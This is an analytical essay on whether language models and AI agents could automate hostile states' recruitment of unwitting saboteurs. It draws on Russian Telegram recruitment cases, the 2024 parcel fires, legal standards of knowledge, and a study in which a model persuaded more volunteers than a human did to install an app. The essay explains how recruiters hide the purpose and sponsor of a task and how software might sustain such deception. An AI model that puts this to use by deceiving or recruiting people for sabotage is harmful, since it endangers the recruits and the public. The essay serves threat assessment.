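# Could conversational AI automate the recruitment of unwitting saboteurs by hostile states?

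## How states recruit saboteurs online

Sabotage is deliberate damage to things a country depends on, such as railways, warehouses and power lines, or, more loosely, to public trust in its institutions. States have long used trained intelligence officers for it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian intelligence services have also used a cheaper method in Europe, hiring strangers over messaging apps and offering them modest sums to burn a warehouse, photograph a railway line or deface a monument. The services often never meet these recruits, some of whom do not know they are working for a foreign state. Iran has recruited people inside Israel by similar means, but the European cases are better documented publicly.

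Much of this hiring happens through typed conversation, which software can now hold fluently in many languages. How much of the recruiter's job software could take over depends on which tasks the job involves.

### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services break the work of gaining a person's help into stages, known as the recruitment cycle. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, gives an account of it for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In MacDonald's summary of Burkett, the cycle ends when the officer hands the person to a colleague or breaks off contact. Before that come five stages:

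- Spotting means finding people who could be useful. An officer at a trade fair notices an engineer who works on radar.
- Assessment means working out what the person can reach, what they want and whether they are suitable. The officer learns that the engineer has debts and resents his employer.
- Development means building a relationship and testing how the person responds to small requests. The two have dinner every few weeks, and the officer asks for a harmless trade brochure.
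- Recruitment is the point at which the person agrees to work for the officer. The engineer accepts a monthly payment for documents.
- Handling covers everything afterwards: training, tasks, meetings and pay. The officer tells the engineer which documents to bring next and questions him about the last ones.

The intelligence employee who recruits a saboteur is called a case officer, or handler. Intelligence services call the person recruited an "agent", but "recruit" is clearer because "agent" can now also mean a kind of software.

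The classic explanation for why people agree to be recruited is MICE: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Payne and Mienie (2023) add grievance, citing Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who felt that his superiors had denied him a promotion he deserved and who spied for the United States and Britain. Their example of ego is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose disdain for the agency led him to pass documents to the Russians. Burkett's alternative to MICE draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence. One of its elements is reciprocity, the sense of obligation that a recruit may feel towards a handler who has helped with a problem.

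All of this takes time. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes development as a long process in which the officer leads the candidate towards formal recruitment. In the same article, Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls a religious man in a country that did not allow religion. The two prayed together, and prayer became an integral part of their relationship.

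Patient recruitment makes sense for a spy inside a ministry, who may be useful for years and whom an intelligence service cannot easily replace. It makes much less sense for someone recruited to set fire to a van, because the task requires no security clearance and the service may need the person for only one night.

### Why hiring moved online

The immediate cause of Russia's shift to online recruitment was a shortage of intelligence officers in Europe. After the invasion of Ukraine, European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover in Europe, according to findings from the risk firm Dragonfly reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Dragonfly also found that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded hybrid incidents (hostile acts short of open war) before 2022 and fewer than one in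 ten since 2024. The expulsions cannot fully explain the shift, because an officer expelled from Berlin could in principle still recruit people there through more traditional means, such as travellers or relatives. Remote hiring was also cheap and deniable, and the tools for it already existed.

*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a January 2026 paper by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a "gig-economy" model in which Telegram, Viber and similar apps have replaced cultivation in person. Participants in the workshop behind the paper also mentioned Instagram, and gaming communities on Twitch for reaching young people. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence research centre, attributes the vast majority of online recruitment to Telegram. Some people were recruited offline by friends and family, according to the German broadcaster DW.

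Recruiters can use cryptocurrency to pay strangers in other countries, and RUSI calls it the most common payment method for sabotage. In these cases it appealed mainly because it was convenient, and the payments that investigators traced were small and technically simple. Cash, bank transfers and payment in kind are also still used.

Criminals were willing to carry out the work, and often acted as intermediaries too. An intermediary, or cut-out, keeps the intelligence service and the recruit from knowing each other, and a chain of cut-outs makes it hard for police to trace an arson back to the service. But Richard Moore, then head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, said in September 2024 that criminals work for cash and are unreliable and unprofessional, so the authorities usually catch them.

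Russia also had experienced recruiters available. The Wagner Group, Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary company, signed up fighters in poor Russian regions early in the war, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023 after his failed mutiny. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Western intelligence officials, that some of Wagner's recruiters now look for financially vulnerable Europeans instead. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026) relays the officials' view that these recruiters, along with former employees of Prigozhin's "troll factory", speak the same language as their prospects and run Telegram channels that show they "know their audience". Their main client is the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, though Babel's *The PMC Wagner propagandists massively recruit agents for sabotage in Europe*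 says the FSB, the security service, is also recruiting more heavily. The officials praise the recruiters' skill in writing for a crowd, but none of these reports describes them as patient in the way O'Shea was.

*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes how three young men burned an industrial unit in east London on 20 March 2024. The unit held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. The men filmed the fire, and the video went to Dylan Earl, a petty criminal of about their age who was in touch with Wagner over Telegram. Earl knew whom he was serving, but the British investigation found that the three men did not know whom the attack served.

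### Counting incidents and people

The most detailed public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. Their first study, *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, found 110 Russian-linked incidents in Europe up to July 2025. The 2026 update, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, brings the total to 151 between February 2022 and February 2026. Poland has the most, with 31. France has 20, Lithuania and Germany 15 each, the United Kingdom 12 and Estonia 11. ICCT concludes that support for Ukraine is the main factor in where attacks happen, although Scandinavia, which supports Ukraine heavily, has few recorded cases.

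An incident often enters this dataset only when an investigation closes, or when new evidence lets the researchers attribute it to the Kremlin with confidence. Of the 41 incidents in the update, 12 took place in the newly monitored months. The other 29 were older cases that had come to light late, including 20 from 2024. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and they rarely identify the perpetrators. The dataset's total of 151 is therefore best read as a minimum, and its counts for the most recent months will always be too low.

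The acts vary in seriousness. RUSI's examples include arson, parcel bombs, reconnaissance and vandalism. Among the most serious was the fire that destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping complex in Warsaw, with its roughly 1,400 shops and service outlets, in May 2024. Polish authorities say Russian intelligence ordered it. That summer, parcels sent from Lithuania detonated at DHL facilities in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. In a less serious case, two Moldovans painted Stars of David around Paris at the request of a foreign handler, and more than a thousand Russian-linked bots then spread the pictures online. The paint did little damage, but the purpose was to start a quarrel.

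Sources differ on whether sabotage is rising. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington counts only arson and serious sabotage, and found two incidents in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. In *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West*, Jones (2025) presented that database as evidence of an escalating campaign. Small Wars Journal (2025) notes that he then found only four incidents in the first half of 2025. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London has since recorded a 16 percent rise in sabotage in the year to September 2026. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that arson incidents rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from four to 11. But the total number of Russia-linked operations in the IISS data, which also cover reconnaissance and intimidation, fell over the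 same period. IISS has also widened its dataset, so Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026) warns against comparing the new figures with those in the institute's 2025 study.

ICCT's dataset, which is more useful on the perpetrators than on the trend, covers 172 people. About 95 percent had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and 44 had a criminal record. Around half did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled in, did the job and left, most of them for a few hundred euros. The largest group was people from former Soviet states, commonly Ukrainians, who had settled elsewhere in Europe. Most of this group were in their thirties to fifties and short of money. Only 26 of the 172 perpetrators (15 percent) held a clear pro-Kremlin position.

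Experts tend to describe recruits somewhat differently. Christopher Nehring, a German intelligence specialist interviewed in Urbancik's *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, describes the typical recruit as a Russian-speaker, often a young man with little formal education who wants easy money. ICCT's data include eleven perpetrators under 18, the youngest 16, but only 25 of the 172 were 21 or younger. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 such people and found that they were typically male and in their mid-thirties.

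Western officials call these recruits "disposable" because they have no special training and the service can easily replace them. They are hired remotely for one or a few tasks, and the service loses little if they are arrested. But the service can still use a recruit more than once and manage them between tasks. Schuurman found that more than a third of his sample took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries. ICCT found that roughly 90 percent acted with at least one other person, and that handlers often began with a trivial task for trivial pay, then gave recruits more serious tasks and paid them more.

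The IISS sorts the people involved by skill. Unskilled recruits, hired in bulk and often online, are by far the largest group. Next are semi-skilled proxies, a growing number of whom use more complex methods such as improvised explosives. At the highest level, Russian officers run the most demanding operations themselves. Online recruitment of strangers mostly involves the unskilled group, which carries out many of the operations but presumably causes less of the worst damage.

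### How often the plots fail

Public sources contradict one another on how often sabotage plots fail. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* reports that in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study, perpetrators carried out 89 of the 110 incidents, or about 81 percent, and the authorities foiled 21. According to The Moscow Times, the Financial Times concluded that the authorities had thwarted more plots than the saboteurs completed, and blamed the failures on the incompetence of amateurs.

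Secrecy probably accounts for much of the gap. A burned warehouse is public, while a security service that stops a plot has reasons not to reveal how it did so, or even that it did. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals*, the ICCT and GLOBSEC researchers think the number of disrupted plots could be significantly higher. The officials who briefed the Financial Times could presumably see some of the hidden cases, but they also had an interest in looking effective. The IISS recorded 29 incidents in Poland between October 2025 and September 2026, of which 16 ended in arrests, but these figures do not show how many plots were stopped, because an arrest may come after the attack.

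None of these datasets covers failed recruitment attempts, in which people ignore the advertisement, ask a few questions and leave, or take a first payment and vanish. Indrek Kannik, who directs ICDS, calls the method "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed and each costs so little. Like a spammer, a recruiter who works this way can tolerate a very high failure rate. A tool that made each attempt cheaper could therefore matter even if it were no more persuasive than a human recruiter.

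### What recruits earn, and why they agree

Money is the dominant motive of the four in MICE. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI's researchers that it is the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one man's estimate, and RUSI's paper rests largely on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw whose participants spoke without attribution. But ICCT reached much the same conclusion from its own case files. Some perpetrators in those cases sympathised with the Kremlin, but all but one of them also wanted payment.

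Recruiters offer saboteurs small sums. RUSI reports offers of a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for serious crimes including murder. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the RUSI paper, describes "almost a pricing menu" in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026). Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received roughly $600 in Bitcoin in 2024 for reconnaissance in Poland. In another case, which a blockchain analyst attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs received around $1,000 each. One workshop participant said that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay people in Western Europe.

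Recruits do not always receive what they were offered, however. Several saboteurs in RUSI's cases received nothing. The 18-year-old convicted in Lithuania of the 2024 arson at an IKEA store in Vilnius had been promised €10,000 but got a used car. Earl's handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 fee for the London fire because he had not waited for their final confirmation. A service would have some reason to pay recruits properly if it expected to need them again, so the broken promises suggest that in many cases it did not expect to. They also seem to conflict with Schuurman's finding about repeat use, most likely because handlers do not treat all recruits the same way.

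Ideology still motivates some recruits. Those ICCT classes as believers were more willing to attempt sophisticated, high-profile attacks and earned more for them, often several thousand euros. Some approached the Russian services themselves. ICCT puts Earl in this group, whereas Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted him. In both accounts, Telegram connected Earl with the advertisement.

### Five stages in one chat

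Transcripts of such recruitments seldom become public, but one appears in OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024). OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, worked with Delfi, Paper Trail Media, ZDF and Der Standard to invent Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking Estonian who worked part-time as a land surveyor and wanted extra money. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media profile and a fake identity document. In July 2024 a reporter writing as Ivanov contacted a Telegram account named "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"). The account had appeared in at least eight advertisements over the previous year on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked channel with 550,000 subscribers.

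The reporters needed little of Ivanov's biography. Automated menus asked for his language and country, and a welcome message said that he and the sender had a lot in common. Then someone asked for his personal details and proof of identity, whether he was working alone, what he had done in the army and whether he had ever committed a crime or killed anyone. The recruiter quoted a price "from $10,000 per mission" and offered Ivanov a choice of several kinds of violence, including murder. The recruiter told him to start with a practice exercise and send a video of it. When Ivanov asked for a specific target, the recruiter told him to suggest one, and the reporters stopped there.

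This exchange contains the whole recruitment cycle in miniature. Candidates spotted themselves by answering the advertisement, and a short questionnaire served as assessment. Development, which takes a traditional case officer months, consisted of a friendly paragraph and the odd smiley face, and the recruiter was otherwise curt. The offer was a price list, and politics barely came up. The recruiter began handling Ivanov before he had clearly agreed to anything, by setting him a first task and demanding evidence that he had done it.

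The crude recruiting style in the Privet Bot chat is probably common. The reporters showed the transcript to officials from five security agencies in Germany, Estonia, Austria and Latvia, and four said it closely resembled cases they knew. RUSI's workshop participants had similar experiences in their own undercover chats, where recruiters wanted a passport copy or a few basic details, checked nothing and presented a list of tasks. However, nobody has tied the Privet Bot account to a specific act of sabotage, and the reporters could not establish who ran it. The crude style may also be most common in chats that begin with an open advertisement, where undercover reporters tend to start, and less common when a recruit hears from an old acquaintance, as many of the Ukrainian refugees in ICCT's data did.

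### Bots, language models and AI agents

On Telegram, as OCCRP explains, a "bot" is any account with some automatic features, and a real person seems to have written nearly everything Privet Bot sent after the opening menus. The menus came from a scripted bot, a program that follows fixed rules, returns prepared replies and cannot answer questions its author did not foresee. A language model, by contrast, has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can write a new reply to almost any message, in many languages, taking account of what the other person wrote earlier. By itself it only produces text, so someone or something else has to send the message, make the payment or check the video. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a messaging account, that plans and takes a series of actions towards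 a goal without a person directing every step. A scripted bot could have shown Ivanov the menus, and a language model could have drafted the recruiter's messages for a person to send. Automating the whole operation, from the first greeting to the final payment, would have taken an AI agent.

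## What it means for a saboteur to be unwitting

A recruit may not know who the sponsor is, what the task is for, or what harm it will do. Recruits are fully unwitting if they know none of these things and partly unwitting if they know only some of them. Officials and journalists often describe people hired online for sabotage as unwitting, though few of those people are fully unwitting.

These kinds of ignorance often occur separately. The men who burned the London industrial unit in 2024 knew they were committing arson, but not whom the attack served. According to the Israeli investigations and indictments described in JNS's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Tehran’s spies*, the overwhelming majority of Israelis who worked for Iran knew they were doing so. Some recruiters opened with "Hello, this is Iranian intelligence". But the recruits often regarded their first tasks,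 such as photographing streets and signs, as harmless.

Someone paid to take photographs can know what they are doing without knowing what it is for. Photographing a public street does no damage and is usually legal, so a person can accept money for it without realising that somebody else will use the picture to plan an attack. Their ignorance is harder to believe when the assignment itself gives them good reason to wonder about its purpose. Handlers later asked some of the Israelis to photograph the streets near public figures' homes. Polskie Radio reports that, according to Polish prosecutors, the teenager convicted of the Vilnius IKEA arson also filmed the fire at the Marywilska 44 shopping centre in Warsaw on instructions from a contact in Russia.

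### The couriers in the 2024 parcel fires

An arsonist necessarily knows about the fire, but a courier may not know that a delivery will cause harm, because a closed parcel can hide the harm as well as the purpose. The parcel fires of July 2024 involved many couriers.

On 19 July 2024 a Lithuanian citizen working with accomplices sent four parcels from Vilnius, according to a statement by Lithuanian prosecutors on the website of the security service VSD. Two went to Britain with DHL and two to Poland with DPD, all with incendiary devices hidden among massage cushions and cosmetics. One caught fire at Leipzig airport just before workers were due to load it onto a cargo plane, one in a lorry in Poland and one in a Birmingham warehouse. The fourth device failed. The prosecutors attribute the plot to people with links to Russian military intelligence, who split the work (moving the parcels, hiding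 them, passing them on, activating the devices) among different and mostly unrelated people. A courier could therefore do his part without learning anyone else's.

Investigators from five countries have identified 22 people who planned or carried out the attacks. Five of them are on trial in Vilnius and deny the charges. The court was still reviewing video and audio recordings in mid-September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). The following account of what the defendants knew is therefore based on testimony and reporting rather than judicial findings.

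One defendant, Vasily Kovacs, told the court in May that he had taken a parcel from Riga to Vilnius as an unpaid favour and had not known what was in it, according to The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026). Weiss and Kopaleishvili (2025), in *Revealed*, reconstructed the parcels' route with reporters from several countries and give a more complicated version. In their account, the request came through Andrei Baburov, a former Soviet naval officer and godfather to Kovacs' son, who said the goods were for a sick friend's relatives. Kovacs made the trip, but no relatives met him. When the parcel came to him again in July, he wondered why anyone needed a string of couriers for something they could post. He went ahead because he felt unable to refuse his son's godfather.

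If that version is right, Kovacs suspected something, though not necessarily a bomb, and did not press the point. Smuggling or customs fraud would have explained the odd arrangements just as well, and Baburov's company advertised a way round Western sanctions.

Another defendant, Daniilas Jencius, described his suspicions in court in August. He had advertised for work online while in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, and a man calling himself Tom offered him some. According to Lrytas' *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026), Tom gave him money to buy SIM cards in Lithuania and hide them in a pet cemetery. Jencius could not find the right grave, so he buried them at a zoo. He told the court he had understood he might be breaking the law, but he was his family's only earner and needed the money. He said he had not known that he was serving a terrorist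 group or what his actions would lead to.

Aleksandras Suranovas, who is accused of handing over the parcels for dispatch, insists that he was only a courier and had no ties to Russian intelligence, according to the news agency UNB. Weiss and Kopaleishvili report that he used a false name for the two shipments to England. That would suggest he knew something was wrong with the job, but it would not show that he knew the parcels would burn.

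Opening a parcel would not always have alerted the courier. The investigators also traced test parcels sent to the United States and Canada, which Weiss and Kopaleishvili describe as trial runs to learn how logistics companies inspect and load cargo. A courier who opened a parcel with no device in it would have found nothing dangerous but would still have been helping to prepare an attack.

### One shipment, two verdicts

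A German court has ruled on a similar question in a separate, smaller case. In March 2025 three Ukrainians sent two parcels of car parts from Cologne to Ukraine, each with a GPS tracker inside. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Für Russland spioniert?* (2026), a middleman in Russian-occupied Mariupol gave the job to a 30-year-old living in Switzerland, who passed it to a 22-year-old acquaintance in Konstanz. The 22-year-old bought the parts and packed the boxes, but the Ukrainian parcel service had no branch in Konstanz, so he asked a 25-year-old acquaintance in Cologne to post them.

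All three men helped send the same parcels, but the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart treated them differently because of what it could establish that they knew. In August 2026 it acquitted the two younger men. Neither had been paid, and neither knew much about the people behind the request. The judges held that the evidence did not show that either man had even thought the parcels might be for a Russian intelligence service scouting sabotage targets.

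The court convicted the 30-year-old. He knew that the trackers mattered more than the car parts, he had tried to avoid leaving traces, and the middleman had promised him money. According to the presiding judge, he could also recognise that the job came from a Russian state body. The court sentenced him to one year and three months, which he had already served in pre-trial detention. *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot tied to Russia* (Blasshofer and Reichert, 2026) reports that the court took into account that he had acted well before any actual sabotage. Prosecutors had alleged that the three also planned to send incendiary parcels, but the judges found no concrete plans to do so. *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot* (Muller, 2026) reports that both the convicted man and the prosecutors could still appeal.

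The court found only that prosecutors had failed to prove the younger men knew what they were involved in, which is weaker than a finding that they were ignorant. The acquittal is still better evidence of full ignorance than a defendant's word, because the judges examined the men's messages and found no reliable sign of a plan to send incendiaries.

### Knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness

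Criminal law has categories for people who partly know what they are doing. A person acts knowingly if they are aware of the relevant fact, for example that a parcel contains a bomb. They act recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason. Wilful blindness, which lies between the two, means strongly suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation. American courts generally treat it as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that to be wilfully blind, a person must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

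German law uses a somewhat different idea, conditional intent, which covers someone who thinks an outcome possible and accepts it. So it mattered in Stuttgart whether the younger men had thought it possible that the purpose was Russian sabotage. Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a lower bar for knowledge of the sponsor. A person can meet its test if they ought reasonably to have known, from what else they knew, that they were acting for a foreign power. Avoiding questions about the client therefore protects a recruit in Britain less than he might expect.

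Not knowing who the sponsor is provides no defence to the underlying crime, such as arson. The sponsor's identity mainly affects whether prosecutors can add a national security charge. But not knowing that the task would cause harm can be a complete defence, so an accused courier has a strong reason to claim ignorance, whether or not the claim is true.

### Recruiters who pose as the police

In most of these cases the recruiter told the recruit very little. In false flag recruitment, the intelligence service instead pretends to be someone else. Ukraine and Russia each accuse the other of doing this to their citizens.

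Ukraine's security service, the SSU (also known as the SBU), says that Russian officers increasingly pose as Ukrainian law enforcement. It says they threaten a person with a fictitious criminal case, then offer to close it in exchange for a task such as arson or a bombing. In some versions, a fake woman on a dating site first gets a man to reveal personal details, and a supposed Ukrainian officer then accuses him of contact with the enemy. In a later campaign, *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, the SSU says recruiters also pose as employers and volunteers.

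Russia's FSB makes a very similar accusation. It says that since July 2025 the authorities have detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot, aged 12 to 22, who attacked police officers and carried out arson on Ukrainian orders. Russian investigators say Ukrainian operatives posed as young women to befriend teenagers, then posed as Russian police to pressure them into crimes. Meduza reports these claims in *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage via popular Telegram dating bot*.

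Both accounts come from governments at war, and each has an interest in portraying the other as preying on its citizens. The people arrested also have a reason to say they thought they were obeying the police. Criminals may be behind some of the coercion. Security Outlines' *The Digital Frontline* describes phone scammers who, according to Russian police, took money from their victims and then coerced them into 34 arson attacks. The FSB called the scammers Ukrainian operatives, but it is unclear who directs the call centres in Ukraine.

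The "dating bot" is a dating service that runs inside Telegram. A scripted bot can handle that kind of service, so the phrase does not mean that a language model did the recruiting. In the Russian account, the "young women" were human operatives who used the service to meet teenagers.

A person who burns an army vehicle for someone posing as a policeman knows that he is starting a fire. He is wrong about who is sponsoring the attack and why, and he may believe that he is helping his own country or that he has no choice. False flag recruits are therefore deceived but not fully unwitting, unless the task itself also looks harmless.

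### How common full ignorance is

Full ignorance appears to be uncommon among known saboteurs. The plausible examples are mostly couriers, whereas arsonists know about the harm. Ignorance of the sponsor is probably much more common, at least in Europe. The Czech security service BIS, as Security Outlines summarises its 2024 annual report, believes that recruits from outside the EU are often unaware that they are working for Russia. Its example is a Colombian, recruited on Telegram for money, who carried out an arson attack on a Prague bus depot. In Ukraine, a 17-year-old passed information on troop movements to Russian military intelligence without knowing who received it. Weiss and Kopaleishvili count about a dozen operatives in the chain that moved the 2024 parcels and call only "some of them" unwitting.

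None of this evidence shows what share of saboteurs are unwitting. ICCT found that few perpetrators were clearly pro-Kremlin, but someone who does not sympathise with the Kremlin can still know that it is paying. The Israeli finding comes closest to a count, but it concerns Iranian recruiters who often introduced themselves honestly, and it covers only cases that investigators pursued. Prosecutors prefer to charge people whose knowledge they can prove, so someone who was completely fooled may appear in the file as a witness or may never be noticed. Latvian police arrested and eventually released Aleksandr Katser, a 73-year-old who had helped with the parcels at Baburov's request, so a count of convictions would leave him out.

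The evidence is biased in both directions, because defendants exaggerate their ignorance and case files probably include too few people who really were ignorant. We can reasonably conclude that most known saboteurs understood they were doing something wrong, but we cannot estimate from this evidence what percentage were fully unwitting.

### Why the distinction matters for automation

Hiding the harm makes recruitment easier, because the recruiter only has to get someone to run an errand, instead of finding someone willing to commit a crime or persuading them to. Most people would run an errand for a friend, and many would do it for a small fee. Software that is bad at talking people into arson might therefore still be able to get someone to move a parcel. Experiments on whether language models can change people's minds are of little use in judging this ability, because a deceived courier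 does not have to change his mind about anything.

The false story is hard to sustain when the recruit asks questions. Kovacs asked a good question about the post, and a scripted bot would probably have had no answer ready. A language model could produce a plausible answer at once. But that answer would also have to fit everything the recruit had already heard and could see for himself, and conversation alone could not have produced relatives in Vilnius to collect the parcel.

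In the parcel fires and the Stuttgart case, personal trust made a convincing story less necessary. Kovacs set his doubts aside for his son's godfather. Baburov won over Katser, an old comrade from the submarine fleet, by sending him photographs of their time in the navy. The two men acquitted in Stuttgart were doing favours for acquaintances. An AI agent that writes to strangers has no shared past with them, so its story would have to be more convincing than the ones these men accepted. It could instead work through one knowing recruit who asks his friends, as the 30-year-old did, but a person would then still be doing the recruiting that depends on trust.

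Deceiving a recruit about the harm also tends to work only once. After the fires in Leipzig and Birmingham were in the news, a courier who had believed he was carrying ordinary massage cushions would have had good reason to refuse the next parcel, and perhaps to call the police. Hiding only the sponsor is much easier, because a recruit who already knows he is being paid to burn something may not care who the sponsor is, and the recruiter can leave the sponsor unnamed.

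## What automating recruitment would mean

"Automating recruitment" could mean that software translates a recruiter's messages into Polish. It could also mean that software finds a stranger, hires him to burn a warehouse and pays him afterwards, without anyone at the intelligence service reading any of the chat. Proof that software can translate the messages is only weak evidence that it can handle the whole recruitment.

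### Four levels of automation

The levels differ in how much a person still does:

- With AI as a writing aid, a person runs the conversation and uses a language model to translate or polish messages.
- With AI drafting, the model reads the chat and writes the next reply, but a person decides whether to send it.
- In supervised conversation, the model talks to the candidate directly, and a person decides only at set points, such as whether to make an offer or assign a task.
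- In end-to-end automation, software carries a recruitment from first contact to completed task with no human decision in between.

In an operation automated end to end, a person would still have to set the goal and supply the money, but the AI would read the candidate's answers and decide what to do next.

An operation can use different levels of automation at different stages, as romance-baiting scams do. In these scams, workers befriend a victim online for weeks, then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some compounds were testing a set-up in which one worker used a model to keep several chats going at once. But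 no insider described a fully automated scam. The compounds reserved the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for senior staff because insiders thought it too important to delegate.

The closest lawful parallel to end-to-end automation is RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, including for physical tasks. An agent can search for workers, post a job and pay through the platform. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 job posts later that month and found that 99 had come through channels built for software rather than through the website. People can use those channels too, so some of the 99 may still have come from people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people, but notes that in practice users give the agents their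 tasks.

Workers on the platform saw the task but not its purpose, and could not reliably tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. They could therefore work without knowing who the sponsor was or what the task was for, even if no one had lied to them.

Intelligence professionals who write about AI usually don't envision end-to-end automation. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), a CIA journal article about intelligence work in general, describes three phases in which AI goes from tool to collaborator to "strategic partner". People make the final decisions even in the last phase.

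### Automation and uplift

Automation is how much of the work AI does in place of people. It differs from uplift, which is what an actor gains from AI compared with the best tools available without it. Either can be high while the other is low.

A recruiter who cannot write Polish may gain a lot from a translation model while still doing all of the recruiting himself. How much he gains depends on what he would have done without the model. If he could have hired a Polish speaker cheaply, he gains little, however good the translation is.

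The scam compounds, by contrast, show that people may have no reason to use software even when it can do the job. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main barrier to further automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Full automation would have replaced most of the workforce but made the business less profitable. That barrier may not last, since the researchers expected prices to fall, and police raids make it risky to keep captive workers in one building.

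Some automation also needs no language model. Privet Bot asks its questions through scripted menus. A language model could ask them more charmingly, but the recruiter would learn nothing extra.

### The argument that automation means more sabotage

The worry about automated recruitment rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Recruiting a saboteur is mostly conversation.
2. Language models converse well enough to do it.
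3. The time of human operators limits how many saboteurs a service can recruit.

If all three are true, then automating the conversation should lead to more recruits, and so to more sabotage.

The Privet Bot chat seems to support the claim that recruitment is mostly conversation, since everything in it happened through typed messages. In one division of about 300 people at a scam compound in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust. That is a share of staff rather than of hours, and the comparison with sabotage is loose. Scam victims can do everything the scammer wants from a phone, including sending money, whereas a saboteur has to act in person and be paid for it. Somebody must choose the target, check that the job was done and arrange the payment.

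Conversation could take up most of a recruiter's day without being what persuades the recruit. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) states, "Money, not ideology, recruits disposable agents." If the offer of money does the persuading, the chat around it is closer to administrative work, and automating it would save time without making the offer more attractive.

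The best evidence that models converse well enough comes from an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, not knowing that one was a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46 percent did so for the model, compared with 18 percent for the human. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

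Installing an app is a much smaller request than setting fire to a van, however. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced manipulators, and the human and AI partners recommended different apps. With 22 people, the gap between 46 and 18 percent is about six volunteers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep a stranger friendly for a week, but it is weak evidence of what the stranger would then agree to do. Still, if Privet Bot's curt style is typical, recruiting this kind of person may not take much conversational skill.

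The claim that operator time is the limit has the least support. A Telegram recruiter can work from anywhere, so the expulsions of Russian officers are weak evidence for it, and The Moscow Times's description of former Wagner recruiters suggests that Russia could find new staff when it needed them. The recruiter may have been curt because he was too busy to write more or because he saw no need to. No public source gives the number of operators or the hours they spend per recruit, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

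Even if all three premises are true, sabotage would increase only if the service wanted more of it. The service could instead use the saved hours to cut staff or to choose its recruits more carefully. A government might also limit the number of attacks to avoid provoking serious retaliation, even if recruits were free.

Automation could still matter even if the argument fails. For example, a model might help a service find more competent recruits, so that more attacks succeed without any increase in the number attempted.

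### Could software replace the case officer?

Intelligence professionals have a similar dispute, but most of it concerns a different kind of recruit, an official with access to secrets who risks prison or death and may work with the same service for years.

The most enthusiastic proposal is *The Digital Case Officer*, a September 2025 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security. It argues that AI can help at every stage of the recruitment cycle and could manage hundreds of relationship-building conversations at once. The paper opens with a fictional case officer in 2028. Her AI system flags a researcher at a foreign ministry and, with her permission, contacts him on a message board. It chats with him for about a week, then she takes over and arranges to meet him.

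SCSP wants these conversations to be supervised. A person would make the final choice of whom to target, and would decide whether to recruit them and whether to assign them any high-risk task. A named officer would be accountable for whatever the software does.

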